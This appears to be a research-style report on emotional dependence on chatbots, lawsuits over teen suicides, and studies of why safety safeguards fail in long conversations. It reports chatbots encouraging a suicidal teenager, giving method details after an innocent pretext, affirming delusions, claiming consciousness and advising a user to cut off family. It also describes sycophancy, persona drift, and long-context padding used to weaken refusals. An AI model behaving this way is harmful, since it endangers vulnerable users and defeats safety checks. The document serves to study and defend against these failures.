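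The effects of voice and topic were small. Surprisingly, text and open-ended conversation produced the most dependence, rather than a warm voice and intimate subjects. However, these comparisons adjust for the time people spent with ChatGPT, and the version they received affected that time. If extra minutes make people more dependent, the adjustment hides part of any harm the voice does. The difference in minutes needs no such adjustment and is the clearest randomised result. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, about 40% more than the 4.35 minutes averaged by people with text.

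The last column shows only a correlation, because nobody assigned people to use ChatGPT for longer. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the month. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and that heavier users' socialising tended to fall (−0.22). Isolation and chatbot use might each increase the other, but a breakup during the month could also leave someone lonelier and more inclined to chat.

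The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain why participants were, on average, slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less after four weeks. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 28. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend whole days with a chatbot, such as Allan Brooks, who averaged fourteen hours.

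### Warmer chatbots and attachment

The UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford University tested more directly whether friendliness creates attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that went with relationship-seeking replies. These replies included jokes, expressions of feeling and claims to have had personal experiences. They added or subtracted the pattern to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to extremely warm. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

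The warm versions produced more attachment than the cold ones. On scales from 0 to 100, people were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their sense of connection and of being understood was 10 points higher. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, and the median model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth. Warmth had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health.

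In the first session, people rated warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points. Companies usually train models on judgments of short conversations, which mostly reflect the first-session advantage. Models trained this way will be warmer than their users would choose after a month.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that over the month they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Some people would fall into this group by chance, because the classification depends on whether two sets of ratings drifted up or down. The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. When the warm version also discussed emotional subjects instead of politics, there was one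 more for every 11.

### Loneliness and time with other people

The evidence of benefit is strongest for the period just after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week, and their average loneliness rating fell by about 7.6 points over a session, from 36.6. Participants had underestimated how much the conversations would help.

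Lasting benefits are harder to find. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-year university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student each day became less lonely. Texting a supportive chatbot eased students' negative moods but reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, pointed out that students have many chances to meet people, and that chatbot companions could be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults. The widower may be the sort of person who would gain most, but a trial on a university campus cannot include people like him.

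In a separate trial, the institute also found that 75% of people who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes followed its advice, but that this did not improve their wellbeing (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*).

A companion chatbot may also be less habit-forming than people fear. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily chats with daily word games over 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chats.

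A chatbot may affect users' relationships even when they don't feel attached to it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot over three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one, perhaps because friends seemed less understanding than the chatbot. They still spent about as much time with other people as before.

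In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, a small effect, and people in that group also saw others in person more often. Their wider wellbeing did not change. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked an AI. Using ChatGPT for such tasks is hardly emotional dependence, but it can replace contact with other people.

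The participants knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for the experiment might have made a point of seeing their friends. How much time people had spent with chatbots each day made no difference to the effect of stopping. This casts some doubt on the idea that heavy use correlates with loneliness because time with a chatbot makes people lonely, since the heaviest users should then have gained most. People who had held their accounts for longer did benefit more.

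These trials lasted only weeks. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive or personal use tended to have lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The effects through in-person contact were tiny, about −0.02 on a standardised scale. The researchers also measured contact and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness may have led people to stay at home and talk to their characters.

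### Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI

The best-known allegation of dependence also concerns Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, downloaded the app in April 2023, according to Legal Newsline, and died by suicide in February 2024. He had become attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024.

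Movieguide's *Google, Character.AI to Settle Wrongful Death Suit* quotes her complaint, which accused the defendants of working to "engineer [his] harmful dependency on their products" and of failing to offer help or notify his parents when he expressed suicidal thoughts. It also quotes an exchange in which Setzer asked what if he could "come home right now" and the chatbot answered, "please do, my sweet king". The reply would be merely affectionate in a romance, but it was dangerous to send to a boy who had talked about suicide earlier in the conversation.

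Experts cited by Fortune (2026) argue that human-like manners, long conversations and memory for personal details encourage people to bond with chatbots. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues supports the claim about human-like manners. It gives little support to the claim about memory, since access to earlier chats mostly made no difference to attachment. But the participants were adults who talked for a few minutes a day, and a teenager who talks for hours may respond differently.

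Garcia argued that the companies had been negligent and should also face strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes law professor John McGinnis, who objected that strict liability could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm.

Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google before a jury decided the question. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed the agreement. Google was a defendant because of its ties to the start-up, whose founders it had hired in 2024. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, for good cause, reopen it. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to settle suits by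 families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court documents did not disclose the terms. By the time of the settlement, Character.AI had barred people under 18 from open-ended chats.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice and further protests. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

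OpenAI had some reason to expect the reaction. In the November 2024 survey, power users had reported slightly more distress than others at changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality. *Irresponsible Counselors* recounts that users of Replika, an older companion app, had also described intense feelings of loss when the company altered or ended their chatbot relationships.

The protests are good evidence that users were attached to GPT-4o, but not that they were dependent on it. Some people preferred its prose, and others may have grieved for a companion that had done them good. We also can't tell from a protest whether the person had been neglecting a spouse or a job.

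Many of the protesters thought that adults should be free to choose their own attachments. On this view, a company that takes away a companion for the user's own good is being paternalistic, as if it were deciding who the user could be friends with. People do seem to want agreeable chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. In the 21-day trial, word games were more habit-forming than the companion, yet few people would ask a company to protect adults from word games.

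A choice made after a short conversation may be a poor guide to what someone would want later. Users in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues lost much of their early preference for warmth within a month. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI for two weeks reported using it less even after they were free to return, and felt more autonomous. However, the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference from the control group.

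Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a less paternalistic standard in August 2025, when he wrote that it was bad if a user wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to. Because this standard leaves the judgment to the user, it would exclude both the widower, who doesn't want to stop, and the climber, who is losing something but hasn't noticed.

The charge of paternalism is much weaker when the user is 14, or when a company only restricts what its chatbot may say. If a companion tells a woman that it will suffer when she leaves, it pressures her to stay, and removing that line makes her freer to decide. Taking away the whole companion overnight is harder to defend, because the people who suffer most from the loss are the dependent users the company means to protect.

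## Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

On 26 August 2025 OpenAI published a description of what ChatGPT does when a user is in distress, and of where it falls short. The company wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly refer a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

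OpenAI's statement is candid, but it does not include a failure rate or a rough number of messages after which safeguards degrade. The word "degrade" could also mislead, because a conversation changes only the model's context and does not wear away its training. Safeguards weaken in the sense that, as a conversation grows, the model becomes more likely to give a reply that its safety training was meant to prevent.

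### The Raine case

On the same day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The claims below from *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) are the parents' allegations.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and loneliness. By March 2025 he was averaging 3.7 hours a day on it, and eventually he and ChatGPT exchanged more than 650 messages a day. The parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and gave him information about suicide methods. In one exchange it first responded with crisis resources, then answered the question after he gave an innocent explanation. This resembles the failure in OpenAI's example, except that here the safeguard failed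 within a message or two, after months of earlier conversation.

OpenAI's moderation software scores messages for harmful content. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but the software never ended a conversation. The complaint contrasts this with ChatGPT's refusal to provide the full text of copyrighted books.

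The alarming rise in flags doesn't show that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened, because flags mark dangerous content and Adam was writing far more messages by April. The complaint also counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, but a reply that offers a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. Comparing how ChatGPT replied to similar messages in December and in April would be more informative. A complaint can't provide that comparison, because lawyers choose the excerpts that help their case.

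When OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025, it similarly objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint used "selective portions" of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. By December the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, so the public may eventually be able to compare them with the complaint.

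The company also said in its answer that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The parents' account could still be true, since a safeguard can work a hundred times and then fail. Judging its reliability would require knowing how many messages called for a referral. One hundred referrals is a little more than one for every four of the 377 flagged messages, but the two counts come from opposing sides, and a chatbot need not repeat a phone number after every message.

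In a filing quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also argued that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm. The company noted that its terms of use prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. Whatever its legal force, this is a strange argument to make about a safeguard, which exists for people who ask for what the terms forbid.

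The case has not reached a jury. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge granted a petition in February 2026 to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI. The coordination order, *Order Re* (2026), lists the Raines' suit. By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would put it outside product liability law.

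### Four explanations for a late failure

When a chatbot gives a dangerous reply nine hundred messages into a conversation, its safeguards may have weakened, but there are other possible explanations.

A long conversation gives the model more chances to fail. Suppose that each reply has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and that this chance never changes and doesn't depend on earlier replies. The chance of getting through *n* replies safely is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 replies that comes to 63%, although the model is exactly as safe at the end as at the beginning. At 650 messages a day, half of them from the chatbot, 1,000 replies take about three days. (Most replies in real conversations concern harmless subjects and have almost no chance of being dangerous, so the sum applies only to the replies that put a safeguard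 to the test.)

The table compares this case with a safer model and with one whose safeguards weaken. It gives the chance of at least one failure.

| Replies so far | Constant 0.01% chance per reply | Constant 0.1% chance per reply | 0.1% at first, rising by 0.001 percentage points per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 99.8% |

After ten replies, a model whose safeguards weaken during a conversation can look the same as one whose safeguards don't. To keep the chance of any failure over 1,000 replies to 1%, a model would need a constant failure rate of about one in 100,000 replies.

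Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because a bad reply stays in the context and may encourage another. For the same failure rate, this clustering means that failures affect fewer conversations but do more damage in each. In the extreme case, a 0.1% failure rate would mean that every reply was bad in one conversation in a thousand, and that the other conversations had no bad replies.

Safeguards weaken when the chance of failure per reply rises as a conversation gets longer, in which case starting a new chat should help. If the chance is constant, a user gains nothing by starting a new chat every hour, since the same number of replies carries the same risk. A transcript from one user rarely shows which is happening, because the user changes too. Someone in a worsening crisis asks harder questions in March than in December, and the model might have failed on those same questions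 in December. Telling the two apart requires a controlled experiment that varies the conversation's length and keeps the final message the same.

Sometimes a message is dangerous only in combination with earlier ones. For example, after researchers hinted at a delusion, Gemini still listed London's tall buildings for them. A model can fail in this way by treating the question as it would have at the start of the conversation, even if its safeguards have not weakened.

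This makes the two problems awkward to fix together. Clearing the history every fifty messages might restore the safeguards to full strength, but it would also erase the earlier warning signs.

The fault may also lie outside the model, in a classifier that underrates the risk in what a user sends. OpenAI acknowledged that this happened and said it was adjusting its thresholds. This error can happen as easily early in a conversation as late in one. The Raines allege that the last photograph Adam sent, which showed preparations for suicide, received a self-harm score of 0%. The software had flagged hundreds of earlier messages, but missing context would not fully explain the score, because the photograph alone would probably have alarmed anyone who saw it.

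Based on the other alleged scores, a system that intervened only above 90% confidence would have done so 23 times, and one with a threshold of 50% would have done so 181 times. The lower threshold would also wrongly flag more novelists and nurses. But even 23 warnings about one teenager should have prompted some response, so if the parents' figures are right, the classifier mostly worked and OpenAI failed to act on the results. Adler came to a similar conclusion about Allan Brooks's case.

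### Imitation and fading instructions

Researchers have proposed several reasons why failure might become more likely as a conversation grows. One is that the model imitates its earlier replies through in-context learning, so each reply may be slightly more accommodating than the last.

Imitation can also make a model safer. If the model has turned down nine requests, imitation makes it more likely to turn down the tenth. On this account, long conversations should exaggerate whatever happened early on, so they would not always get worse. Models can also resist imitation, as some of those tested by Nicholls and colleagues did.

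Anthropic tests for the problem by giving Claude real conversations that have already become concerning and checking whether it corrects course. Newer models do better on the company's multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, partly because, the company says, they are better at acknowledging users' beliefs without reinforcing them. If models' imitation of their earlier replies contributes to the problem, this habit should also help later in the conversation, because a sympathetic reply that doesn't reinforce a harmful belief gives the model nothing harmful to imitate. People who want forbidden content sometimes deliberately fill long contexts with text designed to weaken a model's refusals.

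Another proposal is that the system prompt loses influence. As a model writes each word, a mechanism called attention determines how much weight to give each piece of earlier text. A 500-word system prompt makes up 50% of the context when the conversation is also 500 words long, but only about 0.5% when the conversation is 100,000 words long. Models don't spread their attention evenly, so the prompt's influence won't shrink in the same proportion, but much more text can draw attention away from it.

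*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which Li and colleagues used system prompts to assign characters to copies of an open model, LLaMA-2-70B, and had the copies talk to each other. Within eight rounds, the model had drifted significantly from its assigned character. Li and colleagues attributed this to "attention decay", a decline in the model's attention to the system prompt.

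The finding is good evidence that a chatbot can stop following written instructions, such as an app developer's rule that it should always speak formally. It explains less about the failure OpenAI admitted, which concerned safety training. Training changes the model's parameters, which help produce every word however long the context gets, so conversation can't displace them as it can a paragraph of instructions. The experiment also used an old model, LLaMA-2-70B, and had two copies talk to each other, without a human who might steer the conversation back to its original topic.

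### Drift from the assistant character

Safety training may become less effective if it is tied to the character of a helpful assistant, because the model can still write in the many other voices it learned in pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) argue that training "only loosely tethers" models to this character, and that some conversations pull them away from it. The work came out of two fellowship programmes, one run by Anthropic and the other called MATS.

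The researchers studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and bards. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that represent the text inside the network, and averaged them for each character and for the model speaking as itself. They then subtracted the average for all the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant. This gave a direction inside the model, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it measures how much the model is acting as the assistant at that moment.

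This direction closely matched the main way the characters differed from one another in all three models. The assistant sat near one extreme, close to the consultants, with the ghosts and bards at the other end. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards that end, it became more likely to claim a human name and a birthplace, and when they pushed further, it often became mystical. Qwen normally explained that it was a language model, but when pushed this way it told one questioner that it had been born in São Paulo.

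They then measured what happened in conversation, using other language models to play the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant character while helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern held whichever of three systems played the user.

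#### Does drift make replies more dangerous?

The researchers moved models to different points on the axis by having them play a character in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The further a model was from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Harmful answers were very rare close to the assistant end. The character also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end but the demon gave more harmful answers.

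These conversations lasted only two turns, so they link danger to character and reveal nothing about length. A different experiment comes closer to the failure that OpenAI described. The researchers took conversations that had gone badly and replayed them with the same user messages, while preventing the model from drifting. They did this with a technique called activation capping, which changes the activations in several layers of the network by the rule

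h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the model's activations at a given layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is at or above τ, the minimum is 0 and the activations don't change. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v to bring the position back to 5.

In one conversation, a user became convinced of a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real." With capping, Qwen hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another conversation, a simulated user was growing attached to Llama. Llama was cautious at first, but it later claimed a special bond with the user and finally encouraged the user's wish to leave the world behind. With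 capping, Llama recognised signs of serious distress.

The user's messages were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the change inside the model. This is the best evidence that drift contributes to dangerous late replies, but it comes from a handful of conversations that the researchers or their simulated users steered towards trouble. Keeping a model closer to the assistant character may also make it more cautious even where drift did not cause the dangerous reply.

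On a larger set of prompts, which told the models to play harmful characters, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. The capped models did about as well as before on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. The researchers tried capping only on Qwen and Llama, and regard its use in commercial products as an open problem.

#### Is it the length or the subject?

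One result from Lu and colleagues counts against the idea that conversations gradually wear a model down. The wording of a user's message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous one. If each emotional message had pushed the model a little further from where it was, the wording should have predicted that movement too.

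So the model seems to respond mostly to the latest message, wherever it was before. Additional turns can also make a model safer. In one conversation, the researchers first told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it readily gave unethical advice. They then asked it practical questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and Qwen moved back towards the assistant character. When they next asked for something harmful, it refused in half of the repeated trials.

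This suggests that therapy-like conversations become risky mainly because the user's messages grow more intimate and distressed, and that a similar message might get a similar reply at the first turn. But people rarely open with such messages. Someone who writes at the fourteenth turn that they will never speak to anyone else again has usually received thirteen replies that made this easier to say. So even a model with no tendency to drift on its own can help lead the user to the message it answers worst.

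The experiment has limits that matter for ChatGPT. Its conversations lasted only fifteen turns, whereas Adam Raine used ChatGPT for months, so the experiment would miss an effect that appears only after hundreds of turns. The researchers also needed access to the models' internals, so they could test only open models, which were smaller and less capable than the leading commercial ones.

### OpenAI's repairs

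In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had updated ChatGPT's default model and tested it on a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and selected because the model was likely to fail in them. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. OpenAI also began redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added gentle reminders to take a break. If people take the breaks, chatbots should send fewer replies and so have fewer chances to fail, whether or not safeguards weaken.

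The 95% figure is encouraging but difficult to interpret. OpenAI didn't say how long the conversations were or whether the percentage refers to replies or whole conversations. If each reply in a hard conversation had a 95% chance of being safe, independently of the others, twenty replies would include at least one failure 64% of the time. The failure rate should be much lower in ordinary use.

The figure looks odder beside OpenAI's other results, because the model scored lower in hard conversations generally than in hard long ones. It complied with OpenAI's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. In OpenAI's accompanying safety report, it scored 89% on requests for self-harm instructions, up from 80.5%. The tests probably differed in difficulty or in what they counted as a failure, so comparing these scores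 doesn't show how length affects safety. The relevant comparison is between the new and old models in long conversations. OpenAI said the new model's safety held up better in them, but its written report did not give the old model's reliability.

The May 2026 update addressed a different problem, danger that is apparent only when messages are read together. OpenAI worked with mental health experts to train ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation and consider them when answering later requests. In long single conversations that simulated high-risk situations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

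OpenAI gave no starting points for these gains, so the failure rate remains unknown. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. Safe replies can't exceed 100%, so if their share grew by half, it started at no more than two-thirds. If the 50% means percentage points, the share started at no more than half. Either way, before the update ChatGPT gave an unsafe reply in at least a third of these suicide and self-harm tests. By the same reasoning, it gave an unsafe reply in at least 14% of the tests on harm to others.

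That result is much worse than 95% reliability, although OpenAI published it seven months later. Both claims can be true, because a model can refuse an explicit request for self-harm instructions late in a conversation and still fail to connect an innocent-looking question with something the user wrote an hour earlier.

OpenAI introduced the safety summaries described earlier to address warning signs that appear in separate chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, safe responses across multiple conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI again did not give the starting rates.

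In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT wary of someone in a later chat, and that person would have no obvious way of knowing why. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, but an average over everyday chats would barely reflect the effect on the few people whose summaries were wrong.

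## Whether length itself makes a model less safe

Suppose a man who believes his radio sends him instructions asks a chatbot, in his two-hundredth message, whether to stop taking his medication, and gets a worse answer than he would have in a new chat. The length of the conversation may be the cause, but other things changed too. His earlier messages were about the radio, and the same number of messages about recipes might have done no harm. The model may have made concessions, such as agreeing that the instructions were real. He may also have been pressing it all evening to say yes.

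The remedy depends on what caused the failure. If the amount of text alone weakens a safeguard, starting a new chat should restore it. If the model's concessions are the problem, developers need to get the early replies right. If pressure is the problem, a short conversation can go wrong too.

An experiment can separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed. No study has separated all of them, but several have isolated one or two.

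### Harmless filler

The most direct way to test the effect of length is to add text unrelated to the request. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Refusals Fail* with agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They gave four models harmful tasks, in areas such as fraud and disinformation, along with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. The request stayed the same, the model had no earlier concessions to imitate, and no user argued with it, so any change in its behavior came from the added text.

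The effect of padding on refusals varied by model. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% of the tasks without padding to about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% without padding to about 10% at 200,000 tokens according to the paper's abstract, but to half its starting level according to the main text. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding, then more often as it approached the limit of its context window.

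So length alone can make a model refuse more or less often, but it is less clear whether this made any of the models more or less safe. At 200,000 tokens, Grok was refusing less, but its success on harmless tasks had fallen to zero and its ability to complete harmful ones had also fallen sharply. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A model that can no longer follow its task might refuse or comply for reasons unrelated to safety.

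The main tests also put the padding after the request, whereas in a chat the history comes before the latest message. When the researchers put the padding before the request, performance declined more slowly. Their results probably apply better to an agent reading a huge file than to a person talking to ChatGPT.

In *Is Length Really A Liability?* (January 2026), Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni used filler that looks more like conversation. They asked three small open models 999 yes-or-no factual questions, either immediately or as the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. In one version, the earlier turns were procedural confirmations unrelated to the question. With this filler, all three models gave more right answers relative to wrong ones as the conversation grew. Qwen2.5 did worse with the filler than without it in shorter conversations, but better by the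 twenty-first turn.

In other versions, the earlier turns discussed related subjects, used invented terms, or were meant to steer the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy declined with length only for Qwen2.5 with the misleading turns. Qwen2.5 also answered "I don't know" less often as those conversations grew, becoming more confident as its accuracy fell. With the same misleading turns, the other two models answered "I don't know" more often.

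This is good evidence against the idea that every extra turn does damage. But the study measured factual accuracy, not safety, and 21 turns is short compared with the conversations that led to court cases. Some of the improvement may also be an artefact. DeepSeek-7B answered 14% of the questions correctly when asked immediately and said "I don't know" to 42%, so a few earlier turns may have just made it more likely to attempt an answer.

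Text from a real user seems to be less benign. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of context from each of 38 people and found that models tended to agree with users more when given this context. Memory profiles caused the largest increases, raising this kind of sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. A profile is presumably much shorter than the conversations it is based on, which suggests that what the text reveals about the user matters more than its length. But some models became more sycophantic even with synthetic context that did not come from the user, so for them the presence of earlier text may be enough.

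### The same delusional history for five models

Nicholls and colleagues tested a conversation history with dangerous content. It came from a real conversation with GPT-5 Instant in which a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The conversation ran to 116 turns and about 30,000 tokens (the paper appears to count each message as a turn). By the fiftieth turn, Lee and the chatbot were both explaining odd perceptions as glitches. By the end, the chatbot called itself Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee thought he had an administrator's power to edit reality.

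The researchers then sent twelve test messages to each of five models with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. In one message, Lee proposes to stop his psychiatric medication. They sent four more messages with the full history only, and did not score the replies to one of them. People with psychology training scored the other replies from 0 to 3 on several behaviours. The risk score averages four of them: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it and making misleading claims about AI. The safety score averages another four: challenging the delusion, showing concern, referring Lee to outside help and calming things down.

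| Model | Risk score as the history grew | Safety score as the history grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.77, then 1.50, then 2.12 | 0.71, then 0.31, then 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Rose from 0.90 to 2.08 | No significant change |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.65 with no history, no significant change | No significant change |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Fell from 0.33 to 0.04 by turn 50 | Rose from 1.71 to 2.71 by turn 50, then levelled off |
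| Claude Opus 4.5 | No significant change | 1.96, then 2.79, then 2.47 |

With no history, GPT-4o told Lee that it did not experience emotions or consciousness. With the full history, it called itself "an emergent mind". GPT-5.2 changed in the opposite direction. When Lee asked for ways to test the simulation, it at first rejected the theory but still suggested some perceptual tests. With 50 turns of history, it declined and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed in a way that could put him at risk.

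A longer history contains more evidence that Lee is unwell, which explains part of GPT-5.2's improvement. A single question about whether we live in a simulation may come from a philosophy student. GPT-4o had the same evidence but treated it as a story to continue.

Grok's risk score barely changed with context because it was already high, so a steady score can still mean a model is unsafe. With no conversation history, when Lee asked about cutting off his family, Grok advised him to block their texts and change his phone number.

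Claude became safer when given the first 50 turns, but its score then slipped. In a few replies with the full history, it accepted part of the delusion to argue against acting on it. For example, it told Lee that his awakening was real while urging him not to recruit followers.

In this design, every model received the same final messages, and the same chatbot had written all the earlier replies, so the models' own earlier replies cannot explain why they differed. But the history became more delusional as it became longer, so the design does not separate the effect of length from that of content. Nicholls and colleagues say that length alone cannot explain their results, and they think an equally long but unremarkable conversation would be unlikely to do the same harm.

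The study also used only one conversation history, which was invented. The researchers generated one reply for each combination of model, message and depth, so each average in the table is based on only twelve replies, or fifteen with the full history. They repeated two of the combinations five times each. Claude's replies all took the same position, while four of Grok's affirmed suicidal thoughts and the fifth hedged. Chance is unlikely to explain a change as large as GPT-4o's, but it could explain Claude's drop from 2.79 to 2.47. The scorers did not know which model had written each reply, but they did know how much history preceded it, which might have influenced their judgments.

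### Real conversations with more of their past

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reuses the chat logs of people who had reported delusional spirals to test models on real histories. It takes 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from the conversations of 18 people. For each user message in a stretch, the model under test receives the original conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. GPT-5.1 scores the reply for a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. The next test uses the original conversation without the model's reply, so one bad reply can't lead the model into another, and every model receives the same user messages.

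To test the effect of length on GPT-5.4, the only model in this experiment, the researchers placed up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation in front of each stretch. In the best-known result, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages. The abstract gives these figures without naming a model, but they fit GPT-5.4, which discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of cases in the main test. GPT-4o also scored 30.0% in the main test, but that was the share of replies in which it did discourage self-harm.

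The rise in the failure rate is more informative than its level. The test counts the reply to every user message in the chosen stretches, and some of those messages probably did not call for discouragement, so a "failure" may be a reasonable answer about something else.

Even the rise may not be entirely due to length, because the set of conversations changes as the number of earlier messages grows. Only a long conversation can include a stretch with 350 earlier messages, and people that far into a conversation may write messages that are harder to answer well. The paper shows results for a constant set of stretches for delusional replies and discouragement of violence, but not for self-harm, where the stretches came from only six people.

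The team used a regression to separate length from the example set by earlier replies:

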